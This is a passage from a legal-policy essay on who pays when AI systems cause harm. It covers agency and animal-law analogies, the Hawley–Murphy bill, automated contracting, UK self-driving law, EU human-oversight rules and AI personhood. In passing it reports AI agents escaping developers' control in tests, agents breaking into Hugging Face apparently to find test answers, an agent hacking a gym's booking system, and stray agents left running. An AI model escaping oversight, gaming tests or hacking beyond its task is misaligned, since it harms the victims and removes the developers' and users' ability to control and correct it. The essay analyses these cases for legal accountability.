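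Anat Lior's approach is closer to employment law. In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) compares AI systems to agents whose principals answer for them, and thinks this works better than comparing them to products, animals, electronic persons or slaves. Companies would face a rule they already understand, and victims would receive compensation. The analogy identifies the right defendant, but courts would still need a substitute for the employee's carelessness. If they used an objective standard, Lior's approach would lead to much the same results as Ayres and Balkin's. Making deployers pay whenever a system caused harm would hold them to a stricter rule for AI systems than for employees.

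Both approaches assume that judges can adapt existing law case by case. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* defends this as the only realistic method, because nobody can foresee the complications well enough to design a framework from scratch. The drawback is that judges must wait for cases, so early victims have to pay for the lawsuits that settle the law.

### Dogs, elephants and wolves

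An owner's liability for an injury caused by an animal has never depended on the animal having done anything wrong. Courts in England and the United States traditionally divided animals into tame and wild. The owner of a tame animal, such as a dog or a cow, was liable for an injury only if the owner had been careless or already knew the animal was dangerous. An owner who knew was strictly liable. Lawyers sometimes call this the "one free bite" rule, although an owner could know a dog was dangerous before it bit anyone, for example because it had repeatedly lunged at visitors. Many American states have since made dog owners strictly liable for the first bite too.

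Anyone who kept a wild animal was strictly liable from the start. In 1957 an English judge held a circus liable after its elephants, frightened by a small dog, knocked down a booth and injured a woman inside. He accepted that the elephant concerned was no more dangerous than a cow, but the law treated elephants as a dangerous species, so its training did not matter.

The rule about known danger suits software rather well because every copy of an AI model starts out the same. A company that has seen one copy escape from a test knows something about all of them, whereas one dog's bite is little evidence about other dogs. The 80 or more losses of control that California alleges against OpenAI would count as many such warnings. A company might argue that each new version is a different system, but a court could reasonably reject that if the new version had been trained in much the same way and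 had the same skills.

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard have turned the comparison into a framework that places AI systems on two axes: how dangerous they are, and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them. Weinstock explains in Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) that he first used it eight years ago, in a reading group on self-driving cars.

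| | Someone is accountable | Nobody clearly is |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot that misstates a fare | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

Responsibility for AI agents can be compared to responsibility for animals. The owner of a Pomeranian pays for the harm it does, while the owner of a pit bull also needs closer regulation. For wild animals, Farrar reports that medieval England mostly tolerated foxes and killed wolves. Weinstock would rather tame ownerless agents, giving them reasons to behave like agents with owners. A bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry its owner's identification, as a dog collar does, and a shop could let such agents browse but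 not buy. A draft bill by Senator Mark Warner would take a step in this direction by requiring providers to link each agent to its human operator's identity, according to CyberScoop.

Medieval law also limited what dogs could do. Under the Charter of the Forest of 1217, people who kept dogs in royal forests had to have three claws cut from one of each dog's forefeet so that it could not chase the king's deer. A deployer similarly limits what an AI agent can do by denying it internet access or a bank card.

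### Copied software and agents that start other agents

The framework's second axis combines whether somebody can control the system with whether the victim can find somebody to sue, but one can be true without the other. Farrar presents the July break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, because the agents surprised the people who made them. Yet OpenAI acknowledged within days that the agents were its own. In terms of who should pay, they were closer to a pit bull that had slipped its lead, or to a tiger that had escaped from a zoo, and the zoo is liable for the tiger. It would be a mistake to let companies avoid liability for their systems by losing control of them.

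Unlike a dog, an AI model can be copied ten thousand times overnight. If an anonymous person downloads an open model, changes it and sets it loose, the copy legally has a keeper, but the victim may never learn who it is. California's highest court faced a related problem in 1980 with a drug that many companies had sold in the same form. Women harmed by the drug could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the court let them claim from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) lists this doctrine, called market share liability, among those that courts might use for AI. It would not help much against people who run copied models, because nobody knows how many copies of a popular model are running or who runs them, whereas the drug companies were relatively few and had sales records.

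In theory, it is simple to decide who is responsible when one agent starts another. The owner of a cow usually owns its calf, and Weinstock accepts that he would likewise be responsible for an agent that his own agent had made. He worries that nobody could trace the harm back through thousands of layers of agents to the first owner. He also warns of stray agents, which finished their task long ago but are still running because nobody turned them off. The ownership rule can therefore be useless to a victim without records that show where each agent came from. Deployers could keep those records, and a court could hold it against them if they did not.

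Dogs also differ from AI agents in having no manufacturer. Animal law concentrates on the keeper because there is seldom anyone else worth suing, whereas an AI agent comes from a company that decided how to train it and may still run it on its own computers. An animal can legally have more than one keeper, so a court using the analogy need not choose between the customer who gives the orders and the company that runs the servers. But the analogy does not help with defects that only the developer could have fixed.

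### Who would pay for the missed referral

On this view, the clinic pays the €1,000,000. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the patient would have to show that a careful human sorter would have marked the referral as urgent, but not how the software went wrong. Under Lior's analogy, the clinic would also be the defendant. It could not defend itself by proving that it had chosen a well-tested system, just as it could not avoid liability for a careless nurse by showing that the nurse had excellent references. Under the rule for animals known to be dangerous, the clinic would be liable if it knew that the system sometimes missed urgent cases, even if a careful person might have missed this one too. The nurse would not normally have to pay anything. If even a careful sorter would have missed the referral, and the court did not use the animal rule, the patient would bear the loss.

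### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to add responsibility for deploying AI agents to the main American hacking law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026, would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover both operators and developers of these agents. Hawley had first pitched the bill as a remedy for reckless design and deployment.

The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) gives more of the bill's terms. Operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face both kinds of liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who committed, attempted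 or conspired to commit hacking offences. Murphy said executives might go to prison.

If that description is accurate, the bill is harder on developers than on deployers. It holds developers to what they "should have known", which is a negligence standard, and few serious crimes require so little. A deployer has to know something, though it is unclear what. A clinic that connected an agent to its records without asking what the agent could do might therefore escape liability, while one that read the warnings and went ahead might not. Recklessness in the ordinary sense would also require awareness of a risk, so lawmakers who wanted to hold the first clinic liable would need to create a duty to ask.

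The bill would remove most of the difficulty about intent in the July break-in. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could hardly deny knowing they had the skill. A court would have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable, as it would in a negligence claim. The bill covers only hacking, so it would not apply to an agent that ruined someone's reputation or missed an urgent referral.

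Graham wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it. The bill has not become law.

### Contracts made by automated agents

The law is much clearer when an automated system buys something. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under it, two parties' "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step, can make a binding contract even if no human knew what they did or read the terms. The official commentary treats such a program as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. It also discusses programs that could act autonomously and not just automatically, and leaves courts to adapt the rules to them.

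Under a similar rule in a federal statute of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent made it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The statute does not specify when an action is attributable.

That matters if an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a clinic tells its purchasing agent to order 10 boxes of gloves and it orders 10,000. If a human buyer had done this without permission, the clinic could argue that the buyer had no actual authority, and the supplier would have to show apparent authority. If the software is merely a tool, the order is the clinic's own. The clinic is therefore worse off if the software is treated as a tool than if it is treated as a legal agent. The clinic might still not be bound if the supplier must have realised that the order was a mistake.

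Singapore's highest court considered mistakes of this kind in 2020. The firm B2C2's trading program had sold the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price, after a failure on the exchange Quoine left the normal prices unavailable. The court held that the contracts were valid and that Quoine had broken its own agreement by cancelling the trades. Since programs do not have beliefs, the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known or expected when writing the program, and found that nobody had been trying to exploit a mistake. This approach worked because the program followed fixed rules, and it would be much harder to apply to an agent that works out its own negotiating strategy.

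A United Nations model law on automated contracting, also from 2024, bars the other party to a contract from relying on an automated system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Under that rule, the glove supplier could enforce an order for 20 boxes but probably not one for 10,000.

American proposals have focused more on agents' access to platforms than on their mistakes. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint AI agents to shop and manage accounts for them, and would bar large platforms from blocking those agents. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not specify when an agent can legally bind its user. Someone whose agent bought the wrong flight would still depend on the older statutes and the airline's goodwill.

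### The British rule for self-driving cars

Britain has taken the opposite approach to individual users, at least on the road. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") does not commit offences that arise from how the car is driven, such as running a red light.

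Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which takes responsibility for how the vehicle behaves. Regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. The company is not prosecuted for dangerous driving, but it can commit a crime by giving false safety information or withholding it, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

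The limits of this protection depend on what the user can do. The user-in-charge still has to insure the car, keep it roadworthy and make sure that children wear seat belts. If the car signals the user to take over and allows enough time, the user becomes responsible again when that time runs out. Compensation is handled separately under a 2018 statute. The car's insurer pays people whom the car injures while driving itself, and can then claim the money from whoever was at fault. It may also recover money from an owner who altered the software or knowingly failed to install an essential safety update.

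The British act would not have given this protection to George McGee, who reached for his phone before the Tesla crash in Florida. It would have treated him as an ordinary driver because Autopilot required him to watch the road. Under the act, the driver is responsible for a car that needs supervision, and a company is responsible for one that doesn't. A manufacturer that tells customers they may look away therefore cannot blame them for doing so.

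### When a user has too little control

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, places almost all responsibility on deployers and users. Burgess reasons that whoever receives an offer is free to refuse it. A language model suggests an action and the agent built on top of it decides whether to carry it out, so the agent's owner is responsible for the agent. In this view, the end user has final responsibility for using the service, though providers remain answerable for serious bugs. The argument works fairly well for a company that builds its own agents and tests them before use, but poorly for someone who accepts a page of terms to book a fitness class, because that person is free to refuse the service but may not know what it will do.

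If the agent that allegedly hacked the gym's booking system had shown its Australian user the plan and asked for permission, it would be fair to make the user pay for approving it. If the screen showed only that the booking had succeeded, an ordinary user had no chance to stop the hack. The case for liability is stronger when the user removed the safeguards, ignored a warning or left a stray agent running for months with access to a bank account, because the user could have prevented the harm without understanding how the model works.

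Businesses usually have less of an excuse because they can test a system on their own cases, restrict its permissions, buy insurance and bargain with the supplier. The EU's AI Act already requires deployers of high-risk systems to arrange oversight. A small clinic may be unable to do much of this, but it can still decide not to use the system, which its patients cannot do. That is a good reason to make the clinic compensate an injured patient first, even if the software company should eventually bear much of the cost.

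The nurse is in a weaker position than the Australian or the clinic. The nurse did not choose the system, cannot change its settings and would probably be in trouble for taking ten minutes over each referral. Under the British approach to cars, somebody would have to decide whether the system is safe enough to run without the nurse's attention. If it is, the nurse should not be blamed for its mistakes. Otherwise, the clinic has to give the nurse enough time to supervise it properly.

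The British solution is harder to copy for general-purpose agents. A regulator can test a car on motorways and authorise it for motorways, but the same agent may book fitness classes, write code and move money. The solution also requires an authorised company to take over the user's responsibility, and there may be no such company for a free model that volunteers have modified. Protecting the user would then leave the victim with nobody to sue, unless the law barred such agents from doing anything dangerous or set up a fund to pay for the harm.

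## The view that a human must oversee the system and answer for it

Britain's rule for self-driving cars frees the person in the driving seat from responsibility once nobody needs to watch the road. Many laws and proposals on AI instead require somebody to keep watching the system. A good overseer may still be the wrong person to blame, though people who want a human overseer often assume that the overseer should also answer for whatever the system does. Someone who is easy to blame may also be useless as an overseer.

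### What an overseer is for

The most common reason for oversight is probably the hope that a person will catch the machine's mistakes. Another is to keep the power to overrule or stop it. Using that power can make things worse, as it did on the night of 1 July 2002, when a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller told the passenger jet's crew to descend, and seconds later the jet's automatic collision-warning system issued an instruction to climb. The system's instruction was correct, but the crew obeyed the controller. The cargo plane was also descending, in line with its own system's instruction, and 71 people died in the collision.

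An overseer can also listen to the people affected. Robodebt, which the Australian government introduced in 2016, compared welfare payments with annual tax records and sent out demands for repayment, many of them wrong. *Accountable AI* (Constantino, 2025) recounts that people had to prove they did not owe the money, and that the government had no human check on the system's results. The Federal Court ruled against the government in November 2019. Listening to people and correcting errors are separate tasks. An official who checked the sums before each letter went out would have caught many of the errors without hearing from anybody, while a sympathetic helpline worker with no power to cancel debts could not have corrected any.

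Some people think certain decisions are legitimate only if a person with the proper authority makes them. They would object to a machine that sentenced criminals even if its sentences were as fair as a judge's. However, having a human decide does not guarantee legitimacy. The Dutch government's SyRI system linked data on people's work, taxes, homes and benefits to predict who might commit welfare fraud, and officials then decided whom to investigate. A Dutch court found SyRI unlawful in 2020, partly because the government would not reveal how the system worked.

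The last reason is to have a person who can be held responsible. This works well in the European medicines industry, where a manufacturer cannot sell a batch until a "qualified person", usually a pharmacist or chemist, has certified it. That person has the training to judge the batch and the authority to hold it back. The clinic's nurse also signs each referral, but doesn't have time to judge it or much freedom to hold it back.

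### Approving, supervising and deciding whether to use the system

The nurse approves each decision before it takes effect. A supervisor lets the system act and steps in when something looks wrong. Managers have a third kind of control, deciding whether the organisation uses the system and for what. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission called these arrangements human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. It noted that approving every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

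The clinic might catch more mistakes if the nurse approved fewer decisions. Suppose the system acted alone on 352 of the day's 400 referrals and sent the nurse the 48 it was least sure of, with ten minutes for each. Suppose also that the nurse catches 20% of the mistakes at 72 seconds and 80% at ten minutes. If a fraction *f* of all the mistakes is among those 48 referrals, the new arrangement catches more of them when

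0.8 × *f* > 0.2,

that is, when more than a quarter of the mistakes are among the 48. A system that is any good at recognising its own doubtful cases should manage that. But no human would have seen the other 352 referrals, and a patient harmed by one of them would find nobody's name on it. The change would help to prevent errors and make it harder to hold an individual responsible.

Supervision is usually the only option with AI agents, since nobody could approve every step taken by the about 10,000 agents that OpenAI launched in its July 2026 test. OpenAI could still intervene, but the decision that mattered after the alert on 5 July was whether to use the system, and OpenAI chose to resume the tests.

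Courts sometimes hold managers responsible too. The controller at Überlingen had been working alone at two workstations. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company, including managers, of negligent homicide.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp (2022) writes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that it is supposed to describe the kind of control that avoids responsibility gaps. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) give the best-known account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing, neither of which requires a person to approve each decision.

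Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. This means that it would have acted differently if there had been a good reason to. A stopped clock doesn't track the time even when it happens to be right, because it would show the same time at any other hour. *Meaningful human control* (2021) applies the condition to the people and the machine together, so a nurse who reliably corrected the software could make up for its faults.

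The clinic wants urgent patients to be seen first. If the referral letter mentioned an alarming symptom in a handwritten note that the software cannot read and the nurse has no time to read, the result would have been the same without the symptom. The arrangement would then fail to track the reason that mattered most. A single missed referral does not prove such a failure, because tracking concerns how the system behaves in general. The clinic could test for it by adding invented urgent referrals to the queue, much as airports project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

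A system can respond to some of its users' reasons and not to others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) draws on a distinction between proximal reasons, such as the intention to send this draft now, and distal reasons, which are further from the action. A system's tracking of proximal reasons "can be impeccable while distal tracking fails". At the clinic, the nurse's proximal reason is to get through 400 referrals by the end of the shift, and the system serves it perfectly. A user of an AI agent might approve a hundred steps that each look sensible but together lead to an outcome the user never wanted. The same paper discusses the view that the system must respond to good reasons rather than to whatever motivates the person in charge. On this view, if the clinic's director cared only about speed, a system that served the director's wishes would still not be under meaningful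 control.

The tracing condition requires at least one human, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what the system can do and can bear moral responsibility for it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) links this to the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who think people are responsible for what they do only if the process that led to it is their own. On their view, someone under hypnosis is not responsible, even if they respond intelligently to events, because the process is the hypnotist's.

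The nurse probably fails this condition. Nobody has told the nurse how often the system misses urgent cases or which kinds of letters it tends to get wrong, and the pace leaves no chance to learn. A clinic director who studied the error rates before choosing the pace may satisfy it. But the director may know about the 72 seconds and never have asked about the errors, while an engineer at the software company understands the system but doesn't know about the 72 seconds. In that case neither of them knows enough to meet the condition, even though together they have all the relevant knowledge.

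This is the most useful part of the theory because it identifies a fault that the clinic can correct before anyone is hurt, by making one person learn both things. It is less useful after an accident. If the tracing condition was not met, the theory implies that the clinic should not have been running the system that way, but it does not establish whether the engineer, the director or either employer owes the patient anything. A company could also misuse the condition by sending a junior employee on a course and then naming that employee as the person who understood.

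### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act contains the most detailed legal duties of oversight. They apply to high-risk systems, which, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, include tools for sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy. Article 26 sets out what deployers must do once they have the system, and Article 12, on automatic records, supports both sets of duties.

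| | Developer must | Deployer must |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding** | Enable overseers to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Choose overseers with the necessary competence and training |
| **Disagreeing** | Enable them to ignore, override or reverse the output, and to remain aware of automation bias | Give them the authority and support to do so |
| **Stopping** | Provide a stop button or something similar | Suspend use and alert the developer if the system may be dangerous |
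| **Records** | Make the system log events automatically | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for the police and border authorities.

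The act does not set a minimum time per decision. A stop button does not help a nurse who has no time to see that anything is wrong, so the clinic's 72 seconds could breach Article 26 even if the software company had built every control that Article 14 requires. Constantino argues that Article 14 concerns deployers as well as developers, since oversight fails if either neglects it. The wording of Article 14 is mostly about design, but reading it as applying only to developers would help a deployer little, because Article 26 binds deployers anyway.

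None of these duties applies yet. The act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation published nine days before that date postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates for both developers and deployers as 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to write the technical standards that developers will follow. The clinic's system would have to comply by December 2027 if it counts as emergency triage, and probably by August 2028 if it counts as a medical device. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly,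 but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

An older rule, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. These rights do more to let people be heard than to catch errors, because they depend on the person noticing that something went wrong.

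European data protection authorities said in 2018 that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review cannot be a token gesture.

The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, but SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that applicants would otherwise be unable to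 get an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would have no duty to.

The ruling weakens the defence that a human made the final decision. If the nurse approves nearly everything the system recommends, a court could hold by similar reasoning that the system's label is the decision. A long delay in treatment is surely a significant effect, so Article 22 would then allow such decisions, which use health data, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. But the court did not define how strongly a person must rely on a score. A nurse who overruled the system in 5% of cases might be exercising real judgement or might have noticed only the most glaring mistakes.

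In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles behind the result. Handing over the algorithm would not have been enough, because few customers could understand it.

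### A duty to oversee does not decide who pays

A law can require an overseer without making the overseer, or anyone else, compensate the victim. Breaching Article 14 or 26 of the AI Act can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but none of that money goes to the patient. The GDPR provides for compensation in a separate provision, Article 82, under which the organisation controlling the data processing must pay for damage caused by its breach unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way. The patient would still have to show that a proper review would have led to earlier treatment.

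The duties can affect a claim indirectly. Once they apply, a court is likely to treat a breach of Article 26 as evidence that the clinic was careless. If the software company left out a control that Article 14 requires, the patient could probably rely on the new product liability directive's presumption that the product was defective.

In the clinic case, the nurse who approved the decision is the responsible human under this view, but would seldom pay the damages. If the nurse was careless, the clinic would normally pay the €1,000,000 as the employer, and the nurse might face a disciplinary hearing. Otherwise the patient needs another ground for a claim, such as the clinic's own negligence or a defect in the software. Under a version of the view that followed the tracing condition, responsibility would fall instead on whoever understood the system and set the pace. That seems fairer, and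 the clinic would probably still pay.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Human oversight can change over a system's life. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue first-time prescriptions for topical acne treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

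A reviewer who must approve each prescription before it goes out can prevent a mistake, but one who sees it afterwards can only limit the damage by telling the patient to stop using the cream. Checking a weekly sample protects very few patients, though it may show that the system is getting worse.

If the system makes a mistake with probability *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no mistakes among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/*n*. Even if physicians recognised every error and found none, 500 patients would therefore rule out only error rates above roughly 0.6%, or one patient in 167. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but not for the clinic, whose system in an earlier example missed 8 urgent referrals in every 10,000. There is about a 67% chance that 500 of its decisions would contain no such mistake, so a perfect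 record would be very weak evidence that the system doesn't make them.

Utah had already tried this approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which they would review a random sample of about 10%. In May 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* objected to designs of this kind, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That description is fair, but continuous review is worthwhile only if it catches errors. A better objection is that reaching a fixed number of renewals doesn't justify reducing review. Utah could have required the system to demonstrate an acceptable error rate before each stage, which would take many thousands of cases for rare and dangerous mistakes.

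The Doctronic pilot also addresses patients' wish to be heard. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician to review a case, and the system must automatically refer complex cases to a physician.

Utah dealt with liability separately from the stages of review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for monitoring the system and forbids it to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement does not waive. They would have to prove their case as in any other lawsuit, but Nolla could not use a disclaimer they had accepted as a defence.

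### The calls of November 2026

National leaders now ask for human control in much broader terms. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham was worried about AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on four guardrails:

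- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept away from bad actors.

Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on these lines when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

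The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had made a similar appeal a week earlier at a summit in Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. The next day, speaking to the Security Council about war, he insisted that humans keep control over life-and-death decisions, repeated his call for a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons and warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said the companies that build AI systems must also be held accountable, as companies are in aviation and medicine.

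Burnham mostly wants to keep the power to stop AI, while Guterres also cares about who may legitimately decide to kill and who answers for it afterwards. Having an employee approve decisions one at a time would satisfy neither of them, because an AI system that designs its successor would be too fast for such review. Sparrow made the same point about combat in 2007. Burnham's and Guterres's demands concern whether developers and armies may use certain systems at all, and neither call includes a rule for compensating victims.

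At the summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes when asked whether an AI lab should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency, and she would make it a condition of sale. The switch could limit the damage from a hack, but the bank would still need a court that could make a foreign company pay.

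## The view that AI systems should become legal persons

A bank in Barbados that was hacked by an AI agent would find it much easier to get compensation if the agent had its own money and a local court could order it to pay. A legislature would first have to make the agent a legal person. This idea is less strange than it sounds, but few lawyers support it.

### Solum's artificial trustee

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. He imagined this happening in stages. At first, a program chooses investments and pays the beneficiaries while a human trustee checks its work. Later, the program invests better than people do, so those who set up trusts forbid the human trustee to overrule it. Finally, someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, to save the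 fee and avoid the risk of theft.

One objection is that a program lacks judgement. A trustee told to buy Imperial Russian bonds has to realise that a revolution has made them worthless. Solum imagined a program of his day buying more of them at bargain prices. A current model would probably take the revolution into account, so this objection is much weaker than it was in 1992. Solum also suggested that a human could take over in emergencies. He finds it odd to call this human the real trustee, as some would, if the program runs thousands of trusts and the human never hears of most of them.

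The other objection is that a program cannot answer for its mistakes. Solum replies that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee. He adds that a program incapable of stealing does not need the threat of punishment to stay honest. This second argument is weaker now that agents have broken into Hugging Face, apparently looking for test answers. Solum concedes in a footnote that a cleverer system might commit crimes on its own initiative, such as trading on inside information.

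Whether an AI program could serve as a trustee does not depend on whether it is conscious, because a trustee only has to do the job. Solum treats consciousness as a separate matter, which bears on whether an AI system should have constitutional rights for its own sake.

### A bundle of capacities

Legal personality is a bundle of capacities, and the law gives different bundles to different persons. A baby can own a house but is not liable for breaking a vase. A company can sign a lease and pay a fine but cannot vote. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with two human guardians to represent it. Solum mentions an Indian case in which an appeal court appointed a lawyer for a family idol because relatives disagreed about who should keep it.

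*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) compares two theories of what these persons have in common. The older theory, which the American lawyer John Chipman Gray set out in 1909, is that anything with legal rights or duties is a person. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki objects that animals arguably have some legal rights, yet judges do not regard them as persons. On Kurki's theory, a person has enough of a bundle of legal capacities, and no single capacity is essential. A legislature could therefore give an AI system only the few capacities needed for compensation, such as owning money and being sued.

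Maritime law offers a more limited approach. A claimant can sue a ship and have a court seize it. This is useful when the owner is abroad, because the owner usually pays to get the ship back. Seizing a copy of an AI model would put less pressure on the owner, who could run another copy.

### One defendant with money

The practical case for AI personhood is that a victim could sue the agent itself, without having to find out whether the developer or the deployer had made the mistake, or which of a thousand subagents had done what. Before using an agent, a company would have to register it and provide it with assets or insurance. The victim would sue the agent under its registration number, and its insurer would pay. The insurer could then spend the next few years recovering the money from whoever was at fault. This would help most when the victim cannot find anyone behind the agent, for example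 because its owner has forgotten about it.

However, people who release agents anonymously are unlikely to register them. A legislature can also give victims a single defendant without creating a new legal person, as Britain's insurance rule for self-driving cars already does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a register in which AI systems remain objects, each tied to at least one identified legal person. Software would check an agent's legal authority whenever the agent acted, and the responsible person could withdraw that authority.

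### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament voted 396 to 123 for a resolution asking the European Commission to consider a special status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and a register. Electronic personality was only one of the options it listed, and the resolution did not change the law.

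The Parliament was thinking mainly of machines with bodies. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), Kurki dislikes the phrase "robot trader" for software that buys and sells shares, because nothing about the software is mechanical. The difference between robots and software matters for a register, because a robot is easy to count but an AI agent can copy itself. A legislature would have to decide whether each copy was a new person or part of an existing one.

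More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter to the Commission in 2018. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what even the best robots could do, and they rejected every existing model for the new status. They argued that treating a robot like a human being would give it human rights, and that treating it like a company or a trust would not work because people make the decisions for those. The argument about companies and trusts is strong against an agent that nobody controls, but weaker against one that a clinic has registered and insured. The Parliament dropped the idea in October 2020, when it called legal personality for AI systems unnecessary.

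### Would it be worse than a limited company?

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against AI personhood in 2017. They accept that a legislature could make AI systems legal persons but think it would be a mistake. Limited companies also have many of the faults they expect AI legal persons to have.

Opponents mainly fear that people would use AI legal persons to avoid liability. A firm could assign its riskiest work to an AI person and tell anyone harmed to sue the AI instead of the firm. Limited companies already offer similar protection, because shareholders normally lose only what they invested. In a 1966 case before New York's highest court, a man hit by a taxi alleged that the owner had split a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The court held that this alone did not make the owner personally liable.

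Lawmakers tolerate such results partly because limited liability encourages investment. An article published by the Future of Life Institute traces corporate personhood to the wish to encourage ambitious ventures and new technology. That is a poor reason to give AI developers a second layer of protection, since they can already form companies. Forming a company also leaves some humans liable. The taxi driver is still liable for careless driving even if the employer has no money, whereas an AI person might be the only wrongdoer. A statute could prevent this by adding the AI person as a defendant and keeping every claim against the humans, but a patient with a good claim against the clinic would then gain little from suing its software.

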